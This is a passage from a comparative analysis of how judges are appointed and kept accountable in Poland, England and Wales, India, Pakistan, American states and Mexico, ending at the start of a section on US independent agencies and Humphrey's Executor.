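An opponent, the Supreme Court's new president Zbigniew Kapiński, still had to call the first meeting. He owed his place on that court to the old council. Gazeta.pl's *KRS wybierze przewodniczącego* reported that he called the meeting for 11 June. The members elected Dariusz Zawistowski, a Supreme Court judge who had held the post before, as chair by 18 votes to 3. The council passed 143 resolutions in its first 100 days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026).

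The ballot gives this council a much better claim to independence than its predecessor had. The Venice Commission, in an opinion that Bodnar quotes, had said that fair elections among judges would provide "a factual basis for distinguishing" the two councils. But the ballot also revived the complaint about judges choosing judges. The winners came from a coalition of judges' associations that had led the resistance to the earlier reforms. Judges who disagreed with that coalition gained little by taking part, and the two members with other backing owe their seats to opposition parties.

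Not everyone accepts the result. The president's delegate on the council attends its meetings but says a ruling may still be needed on whether some members were validly elected, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„To nie jest żadna nowa KRS”* (2026). Nawrocki has said he will not automatically appoint the people the council recommends.

### The judges appointed in between

The coalition could replace the council by waiting for its members' four-year terms to run out, but that doesn't work for the 3,000 judges, who normally stay until they retire.

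A bill that the Sejm passed on 22 October 2026 would have cancelled the legal effect of the council's recommendations from March 2018 to May 2026. PCH24.pl's *Rządowe zmiany w sądach zawetowane* (2026), a Polish Press Agency story, sets out what would have followed:

- As a rule, each post filled on such a recommendation would have become vacant, and the new council would have held a fresh competition for it.
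- A judge promoted from another court would have gone back to the earlier post, but could have continued in the present court on secondment until the competition.
- Someone who had not been a judge before could have returned to a former profession, such as prosecutor, or become a court referendary, an official who handles minor judicial matters.
- Parties could have asked for some cases decided by these judges to be heard again, within limits.

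Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 30 November. He argued that the constitution makes judges irremovable and that an ordinary statute cannot undo appointments collectively. Żurek replied that the president did not care about citizens' right to an independent court (WP Wiadomości, *Żurek komentuje weto*, 2026).

Judges are divided too. In Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń* (2026), Marek Antas, who heads an association of graduates of the national school for judges and prosecutors, said that judges appointed after 2017 make up as much as 90% of some courts, and that the bill would have paralysed those courts. Jacek Tylewicz of Themis, one of the associations behind the new council, called the veto catastrophic because litigants will keep challenging these judges' rulings.

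The president's argument is better than the politics around it might suggest. If Grzęda was entitled to a hearing before losing a seat on a council, a judge should be entitled to at least as much before losing a post in a court. The government can answer that only validly appointed judges are protected from removal, and that the Strasbourg court has told Poland to deal with the invalid appointments. That answer is fair for Supreme Court judges, whose appointments the Strasbourg court has examined, but weaker for a new district court judge who applied through the only route open at the time. Even the civil-liberties group Liberties (2026), which is critical of the old system, has doubts about whether the government's plans meet constitutional and international standards.

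Reviewing all 3,000 appointees case by case would treat them more fairly, but it would be slow. Judges already examine one another's appointments when litigants object, and Tylewicz says these reviews cannot keep up. A draft law on gov.pl would instead forbid judges to assess the old council's recommendations. That would make the appointees' positions secure in Poland, but people could still take their cases to Strasbourg.

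The pause in those cases after the *Wałęsa* judgment expired on 23 November, and the European Court of Human Rights announced in *End of adjournment in Polish "rule-of-law" cases* (2026) that it had resumed work on about 1,600 of them. Rzeczpospolita puts the possible compensation at up to 200 million złoty.

The new council may ask the Constitutional Court, whose membership is changing, to review the laws behind the disputed appointments, probably after the new year. In Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko marszałek Czarzasty* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Tomasz Zalasiński explained that the court can strike down a law but cannot write its replacement. Parliament would still have to pass one, and the president would have to sign it. President Nawrocki's term runs until August 2030. The new council's term ends in May 2030. Unless the law changes first, whichever party then controls the Sejm can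 choose the council's next 15 judges without consulting other judges.

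## Britain, India and Pakistan: commissions, and judges who choose judges

Poland's Law and Justice party complained that the country's judges were choosing one another. Judges in India come close to doing this, because the most senior judges of the Supreme Court have selected the judges of the higher courts since 1993. England and Wales gave the choice to a commission on which judges are a minority. In 2010 Pakistan gave it to a commission with a majority of judges, and in 2024 it removed that majority.

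### The commission for England and Wales

Until 2005 one minister, the Lord Chancellor, chose almost all the judges in England and Wales. According to the Select Committee on Constitution's *Sixth Report*, the government said in explaining the change that the old system might allow abuse in future, although it had not undermined judicial independence in practice.

The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 created the Judicial Appointments Commission, which started work in April 2006. Its chair must be a layperson. Litigation Letter's *Judicial appointment* reported 14 other commissioners. The Act originally divided those seats among five judges, two practising lawyers, five more laypeople, a tribunal member and a lay magistrate. According to the judiciary's page *Judicial appointments*, the judges on the commission do not sit as representatives of their colleagues.

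The commission runs an open competition for each post and puts forward one name per vacancy. The *Constitutional Reform Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* set out the Lord Chancellor's three options: accept the person, reject the person, or ask the commission to reconsider. The Lord Chancellor can reject once and ask for reconsideration once, in either order, but must then accept someone the commission has selected. The Lord Chancellor must give reasons for each refusal and can never propose a candidate. The Lord Chancellor still makes the formal appointment, but the commission is in practice the appointing authority.

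In 2013 Parliament gave the minister's role in appointing judges below the High Court to the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary, and made a similar change for tribunals. As a result, a judge rather than a minister can now reject the commission's choice for most judgeships.

### Rejections, empty posts and diversity

Lord Chancellors turned down only a handful of the thousands of names they received in the commission's early years. They may have been happy with the candidates, or thought a refusal would cause too much trouble. Jack Straw, Lord Chancellor from 2007 to 2010, supports the second explanation, at least for the top posts. When a panel chose Sir Nicholas Wall to head the Family Division, Straw asked it to reconsider. It named Wall again, and Straw gave in. In the foreword to Policy Exchange's *Reforming the Lord Chancellor’s Role in Senior Judicial Appointments* (2021),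 Straw cites the episode as proof that the scheme "does not work".

Straw has a reasonable concern about accountability, because the Lord Chancellor answers to Parliament for judges whom somebody else picked. But the episode doesn't show that the panel chose badly. A minister tried to stop an appointment and couldn't, which is roughly the result the Act was meant to produce.

The commission has had more trouble finding candidates than getting ministers to accept them. In 2017 it filled only 17 of 25 High Court vacancies, and it fell short again in the next round. It left posts empty because it would not recommend applicants it thought too weak, not because anyone was blocking appointments. Successful barristers earn far more than judges, and pension changes had made the job less attractive.

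It also has a legal duty to encourage diversity among those available for selection. Women were about a quarter of court judges in 2014 and nearly two-fifths in 2024, but the share of judges who are Black stayed at about 1%. Solicitors, who greatly outnumber barristers, are still less successful than barristers when they apply. That may reflect differences in courtroom experience, or a habit among judges and barristers of seeing merit in people like themselves. A commission with a lay chair limits that habit, but it still relies on judges' opinions of who would make a good judge.

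### How India's judges acquired the choice

India's constitution of 1950 says that the president, who acts on ministers' advice, appoints senior judges after "consultation" with the chief justice. In 1949 the constitution's chief drafter, B. R. Ambedkar, opposed requiring the chief justice's consent, arguing that the requirement would give one judge a veto that the drafters were unwilling to give even the president.

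Indira Gandhi's government then gave judges good reason to want one. In 1973 it passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it and made a more junior colleague chief justice. In 1977 it passed over H. R. Khanna, who had been the only judge to dissent when the Supreme Court let the government detain people without judicial review during the Emergency, Gandhi's period of rule by decree.

The Supreme Court took over the choice of judges by reinterpreting the word "consultation". In 1981 it held that consultation did not mean consent, so ministers had the last say. In 1993 a larger bench reversed this and gave the last say to the chief justice, acting with two senior colleagues. A 1998 opinion enlarged the group to the chief justice and four colleagues for Supreme Court appointments, but kept it at three for the high courts, the top courts of the states. Indians call this group the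 *collegium*, a word that does not appear in the constitution.

For a high court post, the process runs as follows.

1. The high court's chief justice and two senior colleagues propose a name.
2. The state and national governments comment, and an intelligence agency reports on the candidate.
3. The Supreme Court collegium approves or refuses the name.
4. The national government appoints the candidate or sends the name back. If the collegium repeats its recommendation, the government is supposed to comply.

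In practice nobody can enforce a deadline for the last step, so the government can block a candidate by doing nothing.

### The commission that the Supreme Court struck down

India's Parliament tried to replace the collegium in 2014, with almost no votes against. Its National Judicial Appointments Commission would have had six members: the chief justice, the next two most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition would have chosen the eminent persons. Any two members could have blocked a candidate.

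In October 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the commission by four votes to one, before the commission had chosen any judges. Since 1973 the court had held that Parliament may not amend the constitution in ways that destroy its "basic structure", which includes an independent judiciary. The majority held that independence required judges to have the decisive voice in appointments. It objected to the law minister's seat on the commission because the government is the country's biggest litigant. It also noted that the law did not define eminence, though two eminent persons could block a candidate whom all three judges supported.

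The last objection is correct, but the judges could use the veto too. A candidate needed five of the six votes, so at least two of the three judges had to agree to every appointment. No government could have appointed a loyalist if all the judges objected. It could have kept seats empty, as it already could under the collegium, and might have used that threat to bargain for its own candidate. The design was therefore more prone to deadlock than to outright capture, and the court could have addressed the risk of deadlock by changing the veto instead of abolishing the commission.

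The dissenter, Jasti Chelameswar, thought the collegium was too secretive to deserve to keep its power. A year later he had become a member and stopped attending its meetings because it kept no proper record of its reasons. Even the majority accepted that the collegium needed reform, and held further hearings on how to improve it.

### Vacancies, secrecy and family ties

The government and the court spent the following year arguing over a new written procedure. More than 40% of high court posts were empty in 2016, and about three in ten of the 1,122 posts were still empty in 2025. Both sides contributed to the vacancies, because high courts often failed to propose anyone and the government delayed the candidates they did propose.

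The lawyer Saurabh Kirpal's case shows how long an appointment can be delayed. The Delhi High Court's judges first recommended Kirpal in 2017, and the Supreme Court collegium agreed in 2021. The government objected that Kirpal was openly gay and had a Swiss partner. In January 2023 the collegium published those objections, rejected them and repeated its recommendation. That should have settled the matter, but two years later Kirpal was still not a judge.

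Judges can also deadlock among themselves. India appointed nobody to its Supreme Court from September 2019 to August 2021. Indian newspapers reported that the collegium was divided over Akil Kureshi, a senior judge who in 2010 had sent Amit Shah, later home minister, into custody. In 2019 the collegium had planned to make Kureshi chief justice of Madhya Pradesh, a large state. After the government objected, the collegium gave way and sent him to the much smaller state of Tripura, although the law gave the judges the final say.

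The collegium gave no public reasons for its decisions until 2017, and the amount of detail has since varied with the chief justice. Lawyers have long complained about judges' family ties, or "uncle judges", and in May 2025 the court released figures on them. Of the 221 people the collegium had approved for high courts since November 2022, 14 (6%) were related to a serving or former judge of the higher courts. That share is lower than the system's reputation suggests but far higher than chance would produce in a profession of over a million lawyers. It does not count candidates who had a well-connected mentor instead of a relative.

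The appointees also come from a narrow part of society. Of the 715 high court judges appointed between 2018 and early 2025, the law ministry counted 22 from the Scheduled Castes and 16 from the Scheduled Tribes. Together these groups, which have historically faced severe discrimination, make up about a quarter of the population but 5% of the new judges.

These figures don't prove that the profession has captured the courts, because senior lawyers' children often become good lawyers and exclusion from legal careers begins long before anyone applies to be a judge. The rulings of 1993 and 2015 are better evidence. In both, judges decided how much power judges should have, and they chose the answer that gave them more. The 1993 ruling went against the plain meaning of "consultation", and the 2015 ruling went against an almost unanimous Parliament. The judge who presided in 2015 was next in line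 for the collegium and had refused a request to step aside. The rulings don't settle the question, because the judges may have had an honest reason for them, given the history of the 1970s. But judges who wanted to protect their profession would have ruled the same way, and India has no outside body that could tell the two motives apart.

Letting judges choose judges has not ended the government's influence over them either. India's Supreme Court judges retire at 65, and many go on to jobs that the government fills. Ranjan Gogoi, chief justice until November 2019, received a seat in the upper house of Parliament four months later. Nothing shows that the seat was a reward, but other judges nearing retirement could see that the government had such positions to give.

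### Pakistan's reform of 2010

Pakistan inherited the same British court system as India. Its presidents appointed high court judges until April 2010, when the Eighteenth Amendment gave the task to a Judicial Commission. A further amendment soon enlarged the commission. From January 2011, according to the notes in *The Constitution of Pakistan*, judges or former judges held six of the nine seats when the commission filled a Supreme Court vacancy. Four more members joined to fill a high court vacancy, and judges or former judges then held eight of the 13 seats.

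Politicians gave up this power because they feared the army more than the courts. Generals had repeatedly seized power and obtained judges' approval afterwards, and the parties hoped independent judges would refuse it. A small committee drafted the reform in secret so that the army could not sabotage it.

The economist Sultan Mehmood used the change to study whether the method of appointment affects how judges rule (*The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges*, *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, 2022). The government won about 50% of its cases before the reform and 40% afterwards. But the mass movement that lawyers led against President Musharraf in 2007 and the end of military rule in 2008 might explain the fall.

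### Retirement at 62 as a natural experiment

High court judges in Pakistan must retire on their 62nd birthday. The president chose the successors of judges who turned 62 shortly before the reform, and the commission chose the successors of those who turned 62 shortly after it. Nobody expected the reform, and the judges' birthdays had nothing to do with it. Some groups of judges happened to lose several members in 2010 and others lost none, so the reform affected them to different degrees.

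The working version of the study, Mehmood (2021), *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*, divides the high courts into 16 districts, each with four specialised benches for property, tax, human rights and criminal cases. It compares benches within the same district and year, so anything that affected a whole district equally, such as the return of civilian rule, does not affect the comparison. The data are a random sample of about 8,500 cases from 1986 to 2019 in which the state was a party. Lawyers read each judgment and recorded whether the state had won.

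The effect was large. For every 10% of a bench's judges who retired in 2010, the share of cases the state won afterwards fell by about two percentage points, from an average of 48%. In an alternative estimate, which used retirements to predict the commission's actual appointments, the fall was about three points for every 10% of judges replaced.

The best support for the causal claim comes from comparisons where the reform should have had no effect. When judges retired in 2007, 2008 and 2009, the president chose their successors, and the state's victories did not fall on those benches, so the fall after the reform wasn't simply due to new judges being tougher on the government. The reform also didn't change results in ordinary criminal cases, where the state prosecutes but politicians rarely care who wins. The state's victories fell in human rights cases and most of all in disputes over land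 the government had seized, where the fall was about three points per 10%.

Courts also decided cases about a month faster for every 10% of judges replaced with the commission's choices, and more often on the evidence instead of a technicality. The commission's judges were about 35% less likely than the president's to have held office in a bar association, where candidates run on party tickets. Mehmood found no sign that judges already on the bench changed their behaviour when the new ones arrived, so the reform seems to have worked by bringing in different people.

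### How far the study can be trusted

Hashimoto, Park and Wu (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, reran the analysis and rebuilt its main variables. They found a few minor errors that did not overturn the results. They checked the calculations but not whether the lawyers had read the judgments correctly.

That reading involved some judgment. Two teams coded every case separately, without knowing the research question. One recorded the state as winning 48% of cases and the other 56%, according to the appendix to Mehmood, *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*. The main results hold with either team's coding, so the disagreement probably affects the estimated rate of state victories more than the estimated change in that rate.

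The number of independent comparisons is less certain. The study reports 64 benches with an average of 7.6 judges each, or roughly 490 places at any one time, but only 511 different judges over 34 years. Many judges must therefore have counted towards several benches, so one retirement could affect the figures for more than one. Mehmood reports that the effect remains in a test that treats only the 16 districts as independent, which addresses much of this concern.

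The main estimate also depends on judges appointed in a single year under one chief justice, Iftikhar Chaudhry, whom Musharraf had tried to dismiss. A commission under a more cautious chief justice might have chosen differently. A second analysis, which includes appointments up to 2019 under several chief justices, gives about the same result. Its design is weaker because the share of commission judges rises every year, while other things were also changing.

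A bigger difficulty is that a ruling against the state may not show that judges are independent. Mehmood cites the 2017 ruling that removed Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif as an example of independence. The commission had chosen four of the five judges on that bench. Sharif's supporters believed the army was behind the ruling. If they were right, the judges were serving the most powerful institution in the country, but they would still look independent by the study's measure. The result for land seizures is more convincing, because in those cases public housing agencies lost mostly to ordinary owners.

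The estimate that the reform prevents land seizures worth 0.14% of GDP a year deserves less weight. It assumes that the commission replaces every judge, and its land values come from 57 properties.

The study compares a commission dominated by judges with appointment by a president in Pakistan, which has a long history of military rule. It gives good evidence that the commission produced judges more willing to rule against the government. It can't show whether judges need a majority on the commission, or whether one led by laypeople, like the British one, would have done as well.

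### How politicians regained their influence

By 2022 the commission was no longer united, and it failed to approve five candidates whom the chief justice, Umar Ata Bandial, wanted for the Supreme Court. Bandial said the government's representatives had refused them in retaliation for a ruling about who should govern Punjab, as Maik (2022) reported in *Govt retaliated after SC ruling in Punjab CM case*. But the government had only two of the nine seats, so the candidates would have been approved if the judges had all supported them. A writer in Dawn complained instead that giving the chief justice the final say over appointments makes the process more opaque.

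The Twenty-sixth Amendment, of October 2024, enlarged the commission for Supreme Court posts to 13 members and changed its balance. Five members are judges. Another five are the law minister, the attorney general, two members of parliament from the governing side and a person named by the speaker of the lower house. The remaining three are two opposition members and a lawyer. An appointment needs seven votes. The judges and the government side have equal numbers, but ministers and their allies normally vote together, and the events of 2022 suggest that judges often don't.

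The same amendment ended the rule that the most senior judge becomes chief justice. A parliamentary committee now picks one of the three most senior judges by a two-thirds vote, so each of them has a reason not to annoy politicians. The commission also reviews high court judges' performance every year, and can report judges it repeatedly finds inefficient to the council that handles removals. This could help deal with lazy judges, but it could also pressure independent ones.

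Within weeks the new commission chose seven judges for the Supreme Court's constitutional benches, which would hear challenges to the amendment. Lawyers cited in Malik (2024), *'Mission judicial capture complete'*, called the choice a clean sweep for the government. An official replied that one of the seven, Ayesha Malik, had recently ruled against the government. One judge among seven is weak reassurance, though the benches' later rulings would be a better test than opinions of their members.

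In November 2025 the Twenty-seventh Amendment moved constitutional cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The commission fills later vacancies on the court, but the president appointed its first chief justice on the prime minister's advice, and then its first judges on the same advice after consulting the chief justice. The government therefore chose the first members of the court that rules on its powers, though it had given up choosing judges in 2010.

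Political influence is also returning to appointments in Pakistan's high courts. In July 2026 the chief justice in Lahore proposed five serving government law officers as high court judges (Malik (2026), *CJs submit names for additional judges to JCP*). The panels that interviewed candidates for four high courts included no Supreme Court judge (Pakistan Today (2026), *JCP forms high court interview panels without SC judges*). Opposition lawmakers had boycotted a June meeting over the commission's rules (Malik (2026), *JCP seeks nominations for new HC judges*). In August, however, the commission limited one kind of influence by barring its members from nominating relatives and associates (Malik (2026), *JCP tightens rules on judge nominations*).

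That summer President Asif Ali Zardari, who had signed the 2010 reform, was blocking the government's own appointments to the high courts by withholding his approval. Malik (2026) reported in *HC judges' appointment matter may land in court* that in August the government was considering asking the courts to rule that it did not need the president's approval. The government relied on a Supreme Court opinion from 2013, when judges still controlled the commission.

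## Elected judges in American states and in Mexico

Pakistan's reform of 2010 changed who chose new high court judges, but once appointed they could stay until they turned 62. Most American state judges have to win their posts again every few years, so researchers can compare how the same judge rules when the next vote is far away and when it is close. Mexico began electing its judges in 2025 and none of the winners has faced re-election yet, so the Mexican evidence so far is about how judges first get the job.

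### How American states choose and keep judges

American presidents appoint federal judges, who hold office for life, but each state decides how to choose its own. Many states began electing judges in the mid-19th century because governors and legislatures had been giving judgeships to political friends. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, counted 39 states where sitting trial judges had to face voters to stay in office:

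- Eight states used partisan elections, in which judges ran against opponents under party labels.
- Another 21 used nonpartisan elections, in which opponents could run but the ballot showed no party.
- Ten used retention elections, in which the judge had no opponent and voters answered yes or no.

A state can also use one method to fill a judge's first term and another for later terms. Missouri's voters adopted the best-known combination in 1940, to weaken party bosses' hold on the courts. When a seat on the state's supreme court opens, a commission sends the governor three names. The commission consists of three lawyers elected by the bar, three laypeople appointed by the governor and one judge. If the governor doesn't choose one of the three candidates within 60 days, the commission does. The new judge faces a retention election after at least a year, and then every 12 years. Many states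 have copied some version of this Missouri Plan, which its supporters call "merit selection".

The 60-day limit means that a Missouri governor can't block a candidate by doing nothing, as India's government can. Critics of the plan complain that it gives too much influence to lawyers, who will later argue cases before the judges they helped select.

### Sentences as an election approaches

Huber and Gordon studied Pennsylvania, where one would expect elections to put little pressure on sitting judges. Trial judges there first win a partisan election, then face only a retention vote every ten years. Few lose these votes, but that doesn't show that they ignore voters, because judges who carefully avoided offending anyone would also keep winning.

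The researchers examined 22,095 sentences imposed in the 1990s for aggravated assault, robbery and rape. They took account of the crime, the defendant's record and the state's sentencing guidelines. Judges in the same district often face voters in different years, so a general hardening of attitudes to crime wouldn't explain a pattern that followed each judge's own election calendar.

Huber and Gordon's strictest test compared each judge's sentences only with that judge's other sentences. This removes the effect of initial selection, since a judge whom voters chose for being tough should be tough throughout the term. Just before a retention vote, judges favoured minimum prison sentences about three months longer than at the start of their ten-year terms, when the median was about 12 months. Legal limits kept the increase in actual sentences closer to two months. Across all the cases, Huber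 and Gordon attributed 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to approaching elections.

They argued that judges become harsher because voters know little about their work and hear mostly about leniency. If a prisoner commits a new crime soon after release, newspapers report it, and police unions and victims' groups have reasons to publicise it. An excessive sentence seldom gets as much attention. A Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer. In an earlier experiment, almost everyone who read a newspaper report of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer did after reading a detailed account of the court proceedings. A judge who fears the voters may therefore be responding to opinions those voters would give up if they knew more.

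Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania data, but found that judges with a reputation for strictness became more lenient as an election approached, while those with a reputation for leniency became stricter. Huber and Gordon's theory predicts that no judge will become more lenient. The direction of the effect is still in dispute, but in both studies a defendant's sentence depended partly on how soon the judge faced election.

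Judges in Washington State face nonpartisan elections. *Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that their sentences for serious crimes between 1995 and 2006 were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Judges also went above the sentencing guideline range 50% more often at the end of the cycle. Going above the range is the judge's own decision, so a change in the cases reaching court is a less likely explanation.

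The Spokesman-Review reported that the two researchers would not say whether the longer sentences made society better or worse off. The sentences at the start of the cycle may have been too short. But whatever the right length is, two people who committed similar crimes shouldn't get different sentences because one of them came to court in an election year.

### States without a visible effect

Elections don't have this effect everywhere. In *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*, Dippel and Poyker found harsher sentences before elections in only three of the ten states they studied (Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina), according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*. Their best explanation was that judges became harsher when they faced serious competition for re-election. Pennsylvania fits this less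 well, because its sitting judges have no opponents.

Judges in the seven states may also face more electoral pressure than these results suggest. As Huber and Gordon pointed out, a judge who sentences the same way all term may be ignoring voters or trying to please them throughout. The second is more likely where terms are short.

Kansas allows a more direct comparison, because some of its districts elect judges in partisan contests and others appoint them and then hold retention votes. In a 2007 study, Gordon and Huber found that judges in the partisan districts gave harsher sentences. Further tests suggested that this was because the judges might face an opponent, rather than because voters had chosen harsher people. Retention votes therefore seem to put less pressure on judges than contested elections do, though they still appear to put some on Pennsylvania's judges.

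### Campaign donors and the last term

Judges who rule in favour of their campaign donors may be hoping for more money, or the donors may have backed people who already agreed with them. In *Free to Judge* (2023), the law professors Michael Kang and Joanna Shepherd tried to tell these explanations apart by looking at state supreme court judges in their last term before mandatory retirement, who still had past donors but no future campaign to pay for. Kang and Shepherd found that judges tended to favour their donors' interests while they could run again, and that this tendency largely disappeared in the last term.

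If donors had merely picked sympathetic judges, those judges should have kept favouring them in their last term. Judges in their last term are also older and more experienced, but experience alone seems unlikely to make them stop favouring donors. An auditor who hopes that a client will rehire the firm has a similar incentive to please the client. Germany's constitutional judges lack this incentive because they serve one nonrenewable term.

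Banning re-election, however, would not keep money out of a judge's first election. In 2004 the head of a coal company that was challenging a $50 million verdict spent about $3 million to help a new candidate win a seat on West Virginia's supreme court. The new judge later joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that the judge should have stepped aside from the case.

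### Mexico's reform of 2024

Until 2024, Mexico's president chose Supreme Court justices and the Senate confirmed them. Lower federal judges won their posts through competitive examinations. In 2023 and early 2024, the Court struck down several of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's main laws, although he had appointed five of its 11 members. Two of the five often ruled against him, and he could do little about it because they had 15-year terms.

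López Obrador proposed in February 2024 that voters elect every judge in Mexico. His party, Morena, won enough seats in that year's elections to form the necessary two-thirds majority in both chambers with its allies and a few defectors. Congress approved the amendment on 11 September, ten days after its new members took their seats, and most state legislatures ratified it within a day. No other country elects all its judges, according to OEA (2025), the preliminary report of election observers from the Organization of American States.

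Mexico's reform cut the Supreme Court to nine members with 12-year terms. It also created an elected Judicial Disciplinary Tribunal that can dismiss lower-court judges. Those judges may therefore have to worry about dismissal long before the next election.

Each branch of government set up a committee to check applicants' qualifications, assess their suitability and draw lots if too many remained. The committees made their own rules, which differed widely. In January 2025 a district judge ordered them all to stop, and only the judiciary's committee obeyed. The electoral tribunal then gave that committee's work to the Senate's committee, which drew lots among everyone who met the formal requirements, although nobody had assessed their suitability. Congressional leaders later asked the election authority to remove 26 candidates over alleged links to organised crime, but it had no power to do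 so.

### The vote of 1 June 2025

In Mexico, about 34,000 people applied and 7,700 reached the ballot for nearly 2,700 federal and local posts, according to AS/COA. Voters had to choose among 64 candidates for the Supreme Court alone. Candidates could not buy advertising on radio, television or social media. They could spend only their own money, up to about €10,000, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. These limits made it harder for donors to gain influence over judges as they do in American judicial elections, but also made it hard for voters to learn who the candidates were.

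Turnout was 13%, compared with about 61% in the general election a year earlier, and more than a fifth of those who voted left ballots blank or spoiled them. Many voters used printed or digital lists of recommended candidates, which Mexicans call *acordeones*, slang for a student's crib sheet. There were 16 national posts to fill: nine on the Supreme Court, five on the disciplinary tribunal and two on the electoral tribunal. All 16 went to people on the lists that *Noveno Reporte Judicial* (2025) calls the "official" ones. People affiliated with Morena had handed out lists naming all nine winning justices, according to Mexico News Daily's *Who are the 9 judges elected to Mexico's new Supreme Court?*

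The OEA observers noted that the president's committee had nominated six of the nine. The other three were sitting justices whom López Obrador had appointed. Reuters' *Analysis-Mexico's new Supreme Court will likely heavily favor Sheinbaum's ruling party* (2025) reported that most of the old Court's other members had resigned over the reform and declined to run.

The results don't show how many people followed the lists, and some of the listed candidates might have won anyway. But most of the candidates were unknown, so it is very unlikely that all 16 names would be correct by chance. With so few people voting, a well-organised minority could decide the result. Voters formally made the final choice, but whoever compiled the lists probably had more influence over it than most voters did.

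On 20 August the electoral tribunal ruled by three votes to two that the election was valid (Valdés and González 2025, in *Politics*). The minority supported a draft ruling by Judge Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón that would have annulled the Supreme Court election because of the lists. The Senate had left two of the tribunal's seven seats empty since 2023. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government rejected the observers' criticisms and called the election a complete success (LatinNews' *Mexico*, 2025).

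The new justices' ties to Morena are good reason to suspect that the government has captured the Court, but only their rulings can show whether it has. Supreme Court justices cannot serve a second term, so the hope of re-election would not lead them to favour the government. Circuit and district judges can run again, and critics told the observers that this would encourage them to follow public opinion instead of the law.

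### The case for electing judges

The reform's supporters told the observers that Mexico's judiciary suffered from nepotism, secrecy and corruption, and that elections would give citizens some control over it. Even critics mostly agreed that the courts needed reform. Several candidates, including some who opposed electing judges in principle, said the vote had given them a chance to join a judiciary that had been extremely difficult to enter. But they complained that they could not compete on equal terms.

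So the election probably did open the profession to some outsiders, but in the national posts it seems to have replaced a closed legal network with a political one. A country that wants to break up such a network also needs to change only how judges are first chosen, and doesn't have to make them run for re-election.

Accountability is the better argument for re-election, and the American studies partly support it, since many judges change their behaviour when an election is near. But they seem to fear mostly publicity about a single lenient sentence, so they have little reason to be careful in the thousands of cases that no newspaper reports.

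The observers advised other countries in the region not to copy Mexico's model, according to Newsday's *Election observers voice serious concerns about Mexico's contentious judicial elections* (2025). Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Elecciones judiciales 2025* recommends combining the popular vote with a rigorous technical evaluation.

### The next vote, in June 2028

Mexico has moved some way towards that recommendation. The second half of the federal judiciary was due to be elected alongside the 2027 midterm elections, but an amendment published on 2 June 2026 postponed the vote to 4 June 2028 so that the two would not coincide (Ruiz Rubio, *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028*, 2026). States have to follow the new calendar, and Mexico City's congress voted 46 to 17 on 1 October to do so (Vanguardia, *Congreso de CDMX aprueba aplazar elección judicial hasta 2028*, 2026).

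The amendment, Diario Oficial's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2026), requires the three committees to use common standards and knowledge examinations. Each committee will shortlist the four best candidates for a post, down from ten according to Garrigues' *Mexico* (2026), and draw lots to cut the list to two. The president then nominates two people, each chamber of Congress nominates one by a two-thirds vote, and the Supreme Court nominates two with at least six votes.

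These rules should keep out the least qualified candidates. They may do little to widen the political range, because Morena and its allies can fill both of Congress's places without the opposition as long as they hold two-thirds of each chamber. The justices who make the Court's nominations all appeared on the 2025 lists. Morena and its allies could still lose their two-thirds majority in the lower house in the midterm elections, before the nominations.

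The amendment also keeps the electoral tribunal's sitting judges in office until 2028 and lets them run for another term. These judges settle disputes over elections in which the governing party has a lot at stake, and they may now need that party's support to keep their posts.

Mexico will soon have its own evidence on re-election pressure. Except for posts that were already vacant, a lottery largely decided which lower federal judgeships were put to a vote in 2025 and which would wait until June 2028. The judges in the second group got their jobs under the old system and must win election to keep them. If their rulings change as the 2028 vote approaches, but those of judges elected in 2025 do not, the most likely cause will be the vote.

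## American independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

For more than a century, presidents chose the heads of some American regulatory agencies, but Congress barred them from dismissing those officials over a disagreement. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, and probably for most similar agencies. If Congress now creates a federal overseer that can write rules or fine companies, the president will almost certainly be able to dismiss its head at will.

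### The classic design

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is the standard example of an independent agency. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had used the same words in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, and it later gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies.

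The design always left the president some influence. The president picks the FTC's chair, and the White House budget office can pressure an agency through its funding. The party limit is weaker than it looks, because it caps one party at three seats but doesn't oblige the president to fill the other two. For-cause removal mattered most for the opposition's commissioners, since it kept them in their seats after the presidency changed parties.

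### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. Roosevelt had reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and its opinion suggested that Congress could not limit such dismissals.

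The Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). It held that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not an exercise of the president's executive power, because the commission helped Congress by filling in the details of a general law and helped the courts by judging cases. The Court also reasoned that a person who serves at someone else's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" towards them.

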